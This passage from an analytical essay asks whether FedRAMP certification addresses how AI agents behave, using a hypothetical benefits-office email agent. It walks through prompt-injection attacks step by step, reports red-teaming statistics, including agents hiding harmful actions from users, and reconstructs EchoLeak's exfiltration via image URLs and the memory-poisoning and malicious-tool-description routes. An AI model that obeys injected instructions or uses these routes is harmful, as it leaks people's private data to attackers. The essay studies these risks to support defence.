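The risk assessment and information flow controls are easier to satisfy without running the model. A provider could meet the first by naming prompt injection as a threat and judging it unlikely, and the second by setting rules about which systems may connect. Neither is among the controls that assessors of Rev5 Class C services must cover every year. FedRAMP recommends covering all applicable controls in each annual assessment but requires it only once every three years.

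Generally worded criteria can still lead to a test of the model if the provider documents a safeguard for it. Assessors have to verify and validate the measures a provider says it uses to meet FedRAMP's requirements. If the provider of the benefits agent writes that a filter removes hidden instructions from emails, the assessor has to check that the filter works. A competitor that writes nothing about hidden instructions faces no such check, so a provider can reduce the scrutiny of its model by documenting less about it.

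Shared expectations can also make a permitted test routine. Security testers routinely try to inject code into web forms, although the text of SI-10 names no particular attack. FedRAMP could create the same expectation for models by adding a seventh line of attack to its guidance, without changing any controls. The minimum that FedRAMP requires today therefore leaves out the model's behaviour, but an assessor could examine it under the same texts.

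### Microsoft's missing diagrams

Even for ordinary cloud security, a provider may not supply the evidence that an explicit requirement calls for. Dudley and Burke investigated Microsoft's GCC High, a version of Office 365 for sensitive government data. It reached FedRAMP for review in April 2020, after an outside assessor and the Justice Department had both accepted it. FedRAMP requires encryption of data in transit, so its reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the data travelled and where the service encrypted it. Microsoft said this was too difficult. The reviewers suggested starting with the email service alone, and Microsoft eventually sent a paper on its encryption strategy that didn't show where encryption and decryption took place.

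By October 2023, the reviewers had spent 480 hours and held 18 technical sessions without getting the diagrams, and FedRAMP ended the review. A new team resumed it in 2024. The team managed to examine only two of GCC High's many services, found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for and fixed vulnerabilities, and reported that it lacked confidence in assessing the product's overall security. FedRAMP still approved GCC High on December 26, 2024. According to the team's summary, the reason was practical: several agencies already used the product, and a refusal would affect them. FedRAMP attached conditions and a cover report warning of unknown risks.

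Microsoft disputes much of this account. It told Dudley and Burke that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, that Microsoft had found other ways to share the information, and that it has since met the conditions. Its assessor, Kratos, stands by its work, but a former reviewer said Kratos had privately admitted that it could not get the information it needed.

This case involved one unusually large product under the older process, so it is weak evidence of how often such things happen. FedRAMP 20x relies less on written descriptions, which might have helped, but the provider still supplies the evidence. The case suggests that adding a criterion on model behaviour would not be enough unless somebody is also willing to refuse a product that agencies already depend on. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, told the reporters that agencies have to judge for themselves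 whether a service is secure enough, and that FedRAMP's job is to make sure they have the information to do so.

When FedRAMP's reviewers examined GCC High, they could name what was missing because the rules required encryption, but a reviewer who wanted test results for the benefits agent's model would have no comparable requirement to cite.

### AI services that hold certifications

In January 2025, following an executive order, FedRAMP removed its 2024 framework for generative AI, which used model cards. On August 12, 2025, the council of federal chief information officers asked FedRAMP to prioritize conversational AI services for routine use by federal workers. GSA presented the resulting scheme as part of President Trump's AI Action Plan and said its reviews would take a few weeks instead of months.

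The criteria of FedRAMP (2025) took effect on August 18. To move up the queue, a service had to:

- offer business features such as single sign-on, role-based access and real-time analytics
- keep customers' data separate, and let information learned from that data leave the customer's environment only with permission
- show demand from at least five major agencies, or have a recommendation from the chief information officers
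- be available through GSA's main purchasing schedule
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months

These criteria are sensible for deciding which products to review first, and FedRAMP never presented them as a safety test. But a provider could meet all five without telling FedRAMP how often its model makes mistakes. ChatGPT Enterprise joined the list on September 2, and Perplexity was the second service on it by November, according to GSA (2025).

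Companies had already obtained approvals for products sold as agents. Salesforce's Agentforce reached the older High level by June 2025. Washington Technology's *Salesforce’s AI agents receive FedRAMP high authorization* (2025) quoted the company's claim that the platform completes tasks "while continuously learning and adapting", which suggests that it may change after an assessor has examined it. Sierra, which sells an AI customer service platform, announced a High certification in *Certification Equips U.S. Government Agencies to Transform Customer Experience* (2026). The security company Vanta has a Class C certification for what ExecutiveBiz's *Vanta's Cloud Offering Achieves FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* calls an agentic platform.

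Anthropic's 20x product was still uncertified on the FedRAMP marketplace in late November 2026. However, the reseller Carahsoft describes Claude for Government as having High authorization in *OneGov Initiative*. The consultancy Precision Federal notes that agencies can also reach Claude models through Amazon's certified government cloud.

| Product | Company | Status by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
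| Agentforce | Salesforce | High, announced by June 2025 |
| Gemini for Government | Google | 20x pilot, Class B, since January 2026 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | OpenAI | 20x pilot, Class C; Moderate level announced in April 2026 |
| Sierra | Sierra, with Knox Systems | High, announced in June 2026 |
| Vanta | Vanta | 20x, Class C |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Perplexity | Full 20x, Class C; previously Class B |
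| Claude for Government | Anthropic | High, according to its reseller |

Some of these companies claim more for their certifications than the criteria cover. Sierra wrote that its "advanced AI technology meets the most stringent federal security requirements", although those requirements mainly concern the service around the AI. FedRAMP itself has not made any such claim.

OpenAI (2026) was more careful when it announced the Moderate level for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, which lets other programs use its models. It described the evidence as Key Security Indicators, automated validation and continuing visibility into how it operates the service, and left each agency to authorize its own uses. The announcement does not mention tests of how the models behave, though the full package may include some.

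OpenAI also wrote that agencies would soon have access to Codex, its coding agent, through the same certified workspace. Less than a year earlier, FedRAMP had prioritized the service as a conversational product. OpenAI's other suggested uses for its API included case management tools and services for citizens, a description that fits the benefits agent.

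## Model behaviour on inputs nobody tested

The objection to authorizing agents rests largely on how an agent's model responds to inputs no assessor has tested. Assessors never test every input to ordinary software either, so the objection holds only if untested inputs are a bigger problem for a model than for ordinary software.

### Software flaws and learned tendencies

Suppose the office's case system crashes whenever a surname contains an apostrophe, and no tester ever entered one. It will crash on the first claimant named O'Neill. Conventional software often fails like this, but a developer can reproduce the crash, find and correct the code that mishandles the apostrophe, and enter the name again. Because the program treats every apostrophe alike, the developer can be fairly confident that O'Brien will work too without testing it. The supplier can then send the same patch to every customer.

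Suppose an agent obeys an instruction that a stranger has put in an email. That behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and no single line of code contains the mistake. The provider can train the model on similar emails or add a warning to its instructions, then run the email again. If the model now ignores the stranger's instruction, the change worked in that test, but nobody can say which rewordings the model will also ignore. In conventional software, engineers can often trace or prove which actions a given state allows. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) points out that with agents, small changes of wording or randomness in the model's output can lead from the same state to very different tool calls.

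Large traditional programs contain flaws that nobody has found and some crashes that nobody can reproduce. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, made traditional software sound more predictable than it is when it told NIST that such software has a fixed attack surface and that threats to agents differ in kind from threats to it.

People also treat some model failures as ordinary software flaws. EchoLeak, an attack that could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without any action by the user, is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. A company can often block the route by which the data leaves, and an assessor can check the repair. But the model may be just as likely to follow instructions in the next email. A successful retest of the model covers only a sample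 of possible inputs, so it tells the assessor less than a successful retest of code, which often shows how the code handles a whole class of inputs.

### Prompt injection step by step

EchoLeak was a case of prompt injection. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, describes this as the latest version of an old problem, in which a system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Databases used to have the same weakness, because text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can now prevent this with interfaces that pass the command and the data separately, but current agents generally have to combine the two in one input.

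An attack on the benefits agent could go like this:

1. The attacker writes an email that reads like an ordinary enquiry, and adds a passage meant for the model, worded as if the office had written it. The passage asks for another claimant's details.
2. The program adds the email to the model's input, as it does with every email.
3. If the attack works, the model treats the passage as part of its job and outputs a tool call to look up the other claimant.
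4. The case system checks the account's permissions. Unless the office has limited each run to a single record, the account can open any of them, so the system returns the record.
5. The model writes a reply that contains the details, and the program sends it to the attacker.

An attacker can compromise an agent by putting instructions in an email it reads, without stealing a password or breaking into anything. The instructions might be in white text on a white background, but they hardly need to be hidden, since nobody at the office reads most of the emails. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which would compromise every agent that reads it and follows the instructions.

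The former partner's email is a different kind of attack. It asks only for things the office would do for the real claimant, and its only falsehood is about who wrote it, so even a perfect filter for injected instructions would let it through. Both attacks depend on how the model reads an email, but the large studies measure prompt injection, so their results are weak evidence of how the agent would handle the former partner's email.

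### Why checking the form is not enough

Checks on an email's form, such as its length, attachments and hidden text, are easy to run and will stop some attacks. But they cannot show whether the model will obey a sentence that passes them, because claimants give instructions too. An attack can have exactly the same form as an ordinary request such as "Please disregard my last email and use the new address." A rule that blocked every instruction would block much of the office's mail.

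Some providers therefore add filters that try to judge what a text is meant to do. Anthropic uses filters it calls probes in many of its products. They inspect the material that tools return and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. In one of Anthropic's tests, probes cut the share of successful attacks from 57% to 13%. An assessor can verify from the configuration that a probe is switched on, but to validate that it works, the assessor has to attack the agent and count how many attacks succeed.

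Models ignore most instructions that attackers inject into the text an agent retrieves. In the largest public competition with published results, about 97% of attempts failed. Mostafavi therefore overstates the problem by describing any untrusted text that an agent retrieves as executable code, which a computer would simply run. An official deciding whether to authorize an agent still needs to know how often injected instructions succeed against it, and how precisely a test can measure that rate.

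### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose the office draws 300 emails at random from last year's mail, runs the agent on them and finds no mistakes. If the agent mishandles a share *p* of such emails, the probability of *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean run would have a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

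If an agent makes no errors on 300 test emails, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 1%. An agent that mishandled 20 of an office's 2,000 daily emails would pass this test about one time in twenty.

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Mishandled emails at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 a day |
| 500 | 0.6% | 12 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 a day |
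| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every five days |

The true error rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but a test of 300 emails with no mistakes can't distinguish an excellent agent from one that makes 20 mistakes a day.

The office receives 30,000 emails in 15 days, so it has enough old ones for a larger test, but somebody must decide whether the agent handled each one correctly. At five minutes an email, checking 30,000 would take one caseworker 2,500 hours, or more than 300 working days. Checking takes far less staff time for mistakes that a program can detect, such as a changed account number in a case where nobody asked for a change.

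The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that the test emails come from the same population as the emails the agent will receive. Last year's emails may differ from those that arrive in the week after a flood or the month when a new benefit starts. If staff write the test emails themselves, as the office could with its 500 emails in the style of a former partner, a test with no failures is evidence only about the kinds of email those staff would think of.

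When an agent has memory, test emails are not independent trials, because one bad email can affect how the agent handles hundreds of later ones. An office that wiped the memory between test emails would miss this effect. Chu cites an attack called MINJA that used ordinary queries to plant false entries in agents' memories, with a 98.2% success rate. That rate covers only planting the entries, not any harm that followed.

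The assumption fails most badly when someone is trying to make the agent fail. An agent might mishandle only one in a million ordinary emails, but an attacker who finds wording that works can send it again. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks on the same models. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An agent could therefore fail on half of an attacker's emails while still failing on only one in a million of everyone else's.

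Attackers can also keep trying after an attack fails. If an attack works 1% of the time, the probability of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. In 300 tries it is 95%. So the office's 300 clean tests do not rule out a weakness that an attacker would very probably hit within 300 emails.

A hundred emails is a twentieth of one day's mail, and the agent's replies would show the attacker how each attempt went. But Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The office could limit how many emails it accepts about one claim, or have a caseworker review any sender who keeps resending slightly reworded messages.

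### From 11% to 81% on the same model

NIST published an early measurement of these effects in January 2025. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office, travel, messaging and banking software. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task comes across data containing an attack. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting such attacks.

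CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on the tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest attack already in the test framework. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about the target. An assessor who used only the existing attacks would have greatly underestimated the model's vulnerability.

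CAISI also repeated attacks for five malicious tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% after one try to 80% after 25. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each independent try, 25 tries would have made success practically certain, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. CAISI recommends looking at each task separately, since the harm varies as well. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand.

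Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so 81% is not a sound estimate for a current product. The experiment is still useful because the measured success rate rose sevenfold without any change to the model.

### Thirteen models in the same scenarios

The much larger study by Dziemian and colleagues uses a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with government institutes and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, for a share of $40,000 in prizes. A participant controlled one piece of text the agent would read, such as an email or a file. To win, they had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, conceal it from the user.

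In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The equivalent at the benefits office would be an appeal that nobody sees until it is too late.

Participants' attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The highest rate was 17 times the lowest, even though each scenario set the same task and the same harmful action for every model. An assessor who examined only what such agents could access could not have told them apart. This is good evidence for the narrower form of the premise about inference, that an assessor can learn from the configuration what a model is able to do but not what it will do.

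The participants could choose which models to attack, so uneven effort might explain some of the gap. Dziemian and colleagues therefore ran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, skipping the computer-use attacks for models that could not read images. The share that succeeded was 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. A buyer could not have predicted the ranking from the models' general ability, because the correlation with scores on a benchmark of hard science questions was weak and not statistically significant.

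Public results like these give the benefits office some evidence even if it runs no test of its own. If the FedRAMP marketplace shows which model a product uses, the office can look up how that model performed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such comparisons to help people choose a model. The office still depends on someone's test for evidence about behaviour, and can use the configuration only to find the relevant test.

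In one respect, the headline rates are too low for an office like this one. They count an attack as successful only if it also met the scenario's other conditions, which usually included concealment. With 2,000 emails a day, most of the agent's closing notes will go unread, so an attacker has little need for concealment. The most resistant models carried out the harmful action in about 1% to 3% of cases, whether or not they met the other conditions.

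Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single exchange, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew the exact action to aim for. A real attacker would know much less. But the bound doesn't account for attackers who are more skilled than the participants. Successes kept accumulating roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. At the 0.5% rate for Claude Opus 4.5, about 12,000 attempts produced at least one success in 13 of 37 scenarios. The study also left out attacks that develop over several exchanges, which a claimant could try because they can write to the benefits office as often as they like.

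An attacker may not need to practise on the office's agent. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with only small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Someone could practise on a model that anyone can subscribe to and then send the office a single email, which would defeat any defence that relies on noticing repeated attempts. Practising on a weak model is much less useful, since none of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5.

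### One model, rates from 0% to 57%

By September 2026, the best models resisted known attacks far better. Anthropic reported that Gray Swan had tested Claude Fable 5.1 on a fixed set of 1,804 attacks from the competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. Attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15 attempts. Among other developers' models, the lowest success rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. In the tool-use scenarios, which are closest to the benefits agent's work, the rate for Fable 5.1 after 15 attempts was 0.0%.

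Anthropic warns against relying on such figures, because a model can resist known attacks but still be vulnerable to new ones. The company also used Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks through search, trial and error, and human advice. Shade trained on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models and then had 200 attempts at each scenario.

| Setting | Attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 | Injection safeguards | Success per attempt |
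|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, tool use and computer use | 1,804 known attacks | Off | 0.1% |
| Coding | Shade | Off | 9.3% |
| Coding | A stronger version of Shade | Off | 56.9% |
| Coding | A stronger version of Shade | On | 12.8% |
| Computer use | Shade | Off | 0.07% |
| Web browsing | Attacks developed on an older model | Off | 2.6% |
| Web browsing | Attacks developed on an older model | On | 0% |

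Against the same model in the same 40 coding scenarios, the better-trained Shade attacker succeeded six times as often as the other. Even with the probes on, the better-trained attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of them. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since real attackers rarely know their target so well or get 200 tries at it. The scenarios also involved programming rather than casework. The 57% figure therefore doesn't predict what would happen at the benefits office, but the result is a good reason not to rely on 0.1% as a forecast.

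All the successful attacks behind the 57% went through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that answers in place of Fable 5.1 when Anthropic's misuse filters flag a request. This happened to about 64% of the requests in that test. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. The 3/*n* rule would turn this into a bound of about 0.1%, but it does not apply because the filter selected which requests reached Fable 5.1 and all of them came from 40 scenarios. This matters to an authorizing official because a product may answer some emails with a model other than the one in its name, and a test of the named model alone would have missed every one of these failures.

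With all safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attempts in the web browsing test succeeded, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on that rate would be 0.27%. However, there were ten attempts in each of 110 test environments. If attempts in the same environment tend to succeed or fail together, there are only about 110 independent trials, and the bound is 2.7%. Both bounds apply only to attacks like those tested, which nobody had adapted to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards.

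According to OpenAI figures that Cross reported in October 2026, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the attacker addresses the model. It resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, which arrive in material the model reads for somebody else. The benefits agent would mostly face indirect attacks. At that 2.87% failure rate, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 24 independent tries.

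### Improvement without a guarantee

It is hard to measure exactly how much models have improved since January 2025, because the tests changed too. Comparisons within one test are more reliable. The competition's 2,679 attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% of the time against the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. This difference probably overstates the progress, because participants had tailored some of the attacks to the older model and none to the newer one. For this reason, Anthropic excludes models used in the competitions from its own comparison.

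Newer or more expensive models are not always more resistant to attack. With both models using extended reasoning and no probes, the stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 19% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 91% against Claude Opus 5. A buyer who had seen only the results on the fixed set of known attacks would have thought Opus 5 very safe, because it was among the best models tested there, with an attack success rate of 0.4%.

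None of these results supports a guarantee. Gray Swan keeps running the competition with new attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and a newer contest with prizes for breaking agents in the form companies sell them. The security company PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark to have recorded a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, though the company has an interest in finding weaknesses that others have missed. If it is right, the model got a perfect score on every other known benchmark even though at least one attack worked against it.

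An authorizing official can accept a risk without a guarantee, as with ordinary software, but needs some idea of how large the risk is. The tests give a range of estimates for the risk from a determined attacker, and that range depends mostly on how hard the testers tried. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist attacks will not be enough, and call for designs that limit what an agent can do and prevent untrusted text from steering it.

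## Tool use and delegated permissions

An assessor can check an agent's permissions without running the model, and will find a good reason for each of the benefits agent's permissions.

The agent can still do harm by combining these permissions. If it obeys an injected instruction to send one claimant's details to another person, no single step breaks a rule, because the office wants its agent to read emails, open records and answer people who write in.

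A list of forbidden action sequences would not help much, because the agent also looks up a record and then sends a reply when a claimant asks about her own housing supplement. The harmful run differs only in that the record belongs to someone else, and neither the case system nor the mail server has enough information to detect this. The case system logs which record the agent opened but not where the contents went. The mail server has the recipient's address but nothing that links the text to a record.

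### The confused deputy

Programs could be made to misuse their permissions long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its users could run a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the computer can run, and name a file to receive the debugging output. Tymshare let the compiler write to files in its home directory so that it could keep statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

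A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority for them. Hardy traced the problem to "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler in his example had its own permission to write in a directory and also acted with the permissions of whoever ran it, but it could not specify which permission it was using for a given file.

Having the compiler refuse certain file names would not have solved the problem. Refusing every name in its home directory would have blocked users with a legitimate reason to write there, and refusing only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code for the debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler a new permission for an unrelated purpose. The same can happen with an agent. If the benefits agent could only read records and draft notes for caseworkers, its access to every record would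 be fairly safe. If the office then gave it an email tool for appointment reminders, the agent could leak the records it was already allowed to read.

Tymshare first added a command for choosing between the compiler's two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler uses it to write to that file. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it, and so cannot trick the compiler into writing to it.

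If the program around the benefits agent gave each run a token for one record, the effect would be the same as with just-in-time permission. Other claimants' records would be safe, but the former partner would still get a token for the record he wants.

The agent is also harder to fix than the compiler. For each line that wrote to a file, whoever wrote the compiler knew whether the file was for the user or the company, and lacked only a way to express it. No line of the agent's code marks whether a tool call serves the office's instructions or the stranger's email.

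### Permission and intention

Access controls determine whether an account may take an action. The case system compares the account, the action and the record with a list, which an assessor can check. This comparison doesn't establish whether the user wanted the action, because that depends on what the user had in mind.

In ordinary office software, if a user had permission to do something, it is usually safe to assume that they intended to do it. If a caseworker changes an account number, the office can presume that the change was deliberate and can ask the caseworker why. When the agent changes one, its account's permission doesn't show where the idea for the change came from.

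It is not obvious who the user is. The office set up the agent, the claimant is entitled to the money, and the former partner wrote the email. The agent did exactly what the former partner wanted, but the claimant's wishes are what matter, and she took no part in the exchange.

### Tools from other companies

Suppose the office wants to add a fourth tool, a translation service run by another company, for emails in other languages. FedRAMP's rules for the service depend on how it reaches the agent. If the agent's provider builds it into the product and it is likely to handle federal data, the provider has to document it as a third-party resource within the assessment scope. If the office connects the service itself, the office has to assess the connection. If the provider supplies a connector as separate software that the agency installs and runs on its own systems, FedRAMP treats that software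 as entirely outside the programme. The same tool could appear in the certification package, in the office's own authorization, or in neither if the office overlooks it.

The provider decides what belongs in the scope, subject to FedRAMP's rules, and must document how information flows through everything in it. It may add material about components outside the scope if it clearly marks them as uncertified. According to FedRAMP's changelog (2026), the marketplace's third-party listings separate certified resources from uncertified ones, and since November 10 product pages have also shown a description and availability date for each certified service. The office could therefore find out whether the translation company has its own certification.

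These documents describe where claimants' information goes, which is the usual concern with an outside supplier. With an agent, the assessor also needs to know who wrote the text that the tool adds to the model's input. That input includes the translation and also the tool's description, which the translation company may have written. Chu warns that a malicious tool server can look legitimate to the agent and use hidden instructions in its tool descriptions to make the agent leak data. The translation company could do this without its own access to the case records, because the agent already has access.

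Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for describing tools to models. Chu counted seven peer-reviewed papers on its security by April 2026, but found no published defence against attacks that work through outside suppliers and build up over several sessions. Chu's survey covers only 18 papers on defences and leaves out most of what companies do privately, so it is weak evidence about what a good provider can offer.

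### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from the emails and files they can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a way to steal data through it with a single email, a flaw they named EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public material:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business but contains instructions for Copilot. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions lets it through.
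2. The employee later asks Copilot about an internal matter, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files.
3. Copilot follows the email's instructions and puts an image in its answer. The web address of the image contains confidential details from the files. Microsoft had a filter to remove outside links, but it missed this way of writing them.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically and so sends the address, with the details in it, towards the attacker. Microsoft allowed images only from approved domains, but one of its own services on the approved list would pass the request on.

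EchoLeak did not require the employee to click on anything. Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both disclosed it publicly in June. Microsoft said there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack against a customer, so EchoLeak is a demonstration rather than a known breach.

The access checks all worked as designed. The employee could read the files, Copilot had the employee's permissions, and the software could load images through Microsoft's service. The software developer Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, described the danger as a "lethal trifecta" of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. A system that lacks any of the three cannot leak data this way. The benefits agent has all three and needs them for its work.

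Reddy and Gujral also matched the steps of the attack to controls in SP 800-53.

| Step | Related controls |
|---|---|
| An outside email brings in hidden instructions | Input validation, spam protection, monitoring |
| Copilot retrieves the email alongside internal files | Least privilege |
| The answer contains a link or image address with the data in it | Information flow enforcement, boundary protection, monitoring |
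| An approved service passes the request on | Information flow enforcement, boundary protection, monitoring |
| Copilot does not mention the email to the employee | Content, generation and review of audit records |

The list is good evidence for general controls, because the catalogue has something relevant at every step. But Microsoft already had safeguards at several of these points, and the attack got past them. Finding the gaps also required different methods. Somebody had to write deceptive emails and try them to find the gap in the injection filter. An ordinary security tester could have found the gap in the list of approved domains without running the model, by checking whether any service on the list forwarded requests elsewhere.

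Reddy and Gujral expect that strictly limiting where the software may load images from would stop the automatic leak, even after the model has obeyed the email. They ran no experiments, but the prediction follows from how the attack works. The stolen details can't leave if the employee's software never contacts the attacker's server, directly or through another service.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies the accusation.

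Constantin (2026) summarised Binance's incident report in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and, after several interviews, got him to download a coding test containing malware. On October 20, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals. Within four minutes, they had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP, and then moved on to others.

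People disagree about how much AI contributed to the Binance theft. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, attributed the theft to employees using AI to write their software. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the use of Binance's own AI tool the only novelty. Segal says the rest of the attack used a tampered developer tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad permission for deploying software, and "none of it required a model". Cybore sells a product for detecting suspicious video calls, so Segal has some interest in stressing the fake interview, but the list matches Binance's account.

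AI may also have mattered indirectly. A co-chief executive of Binance said in late November that the company had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). If the attackers used any of those permissions, the decision to adopt AI contributed to the theft, even though most of the steps needed no model. There is less reason to think that AI agents ran the operation afterwards. Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reported that the tracing company Elliptic followed the money through 12,000 wallets and found no evidence of decisions by AI agents.

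These accounts do not establish how the attackers used the internal tool. They may have tricked its model into acting for them, which would make it a confused deputy. Or they may have used the tool from the engineer's computer and under his name, just as he could, in which case any powerful internal tool would have worked just as well. Testing the model's resistance to prompt injection might have revealed that it could be tricked, but would have been irrelevant to a stolen login.

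Conventional controls were relevant at almost every other step. Rules on installing software apply to the tampered tool and the coding test, and Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. Least privilege applies to the deployment permission. The final step is the most instructive for agents. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, said there was no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked. The attackers apparently didn't need the keys, because the signing service signed what they submitted. Their credentials were genuine, so a check of the account's permissions would have approved the request. An hourly withdrawal limit, or a second person's approval for large withdrawals, would probably have reduced the loss regardless of what the AI tool had done.

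Binance has since responded with ordinary security measures. It has rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026). It will also restrict employees to the information their jobs require and bring in three outside companies for audits, according to EconoTimes.

### The containment argument

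Defenders of the existing frameworks can build a strong reply on cases like these. They can concede that nobody knows what a model will do with an untested email, and argue that an authorizing official does not need to know. The reply relies on containment, which means limiting harm through restrictions outside the model that hold whatever the model outputs:

1. A model produces only text. It does harm only when another program carries out a tool call or delivers a reply.
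2. That other program is ordinary software, which can refuse any call that breaks a fixed rule.
3. Assessors have good methods for checking whether such rules exist and work.
4. An assessor can therefore assume the worst about the model, that it will obey every attacker, and still work out the most harm it can do.

If the official can accept that much harm, the decision no longer depends on the model's behaviour. Web browsers already work this way. They run unvetted code from millions of websites, but confine it so that a page from one site cannot read a user's files or mail.

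Assessing an agent's tools and permissions avoids the main weakness of behavioural tests, which is that the results depend on how hard the testers tried. An agent without a deletion tool cannot delete a record, however often attacks on its model succeed. This approach also provides better evidence, because an assessor who reads the few lines of code that compare a record number with a token, and tries them on some examples, learns how they treat every record. The restrictions hold even if the provider replaces the model, as long as nobody changes the restrictions themselves.

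Containment can also deal with harmful sequences of actions if it restricts the flow of information as well as single actions. The benefits office could add a rule that replies go only to the email address in the record the agent opened. A program enforcing this rule has to combine information that the case system and the mail server hold separately. SP 800-53 has a control for such rules, information flow enforcement, which FedRAMP linked in October 2026 to the requirement that providers document their information flows. With this rule in place, someone who emails to ask for another claimant's details receives nothing, even if the model follows the email's instructions completely.

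An attacker can still look for a longer sequence of requests. For example, someone who knows a claim number could write once to report a new email address and again to ask for a summary of the claim. Both runs follow every rule, and the summary goes to the address on file, which now belongs to the attacker. The office can block this by having a caseworker confirm each new address with the claimant, though this delays claimants who really have changed their address. Someone has to think of the sequence first, but an assessor can then check the fix by ordinary methods.

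### Keeping instructions apart from data

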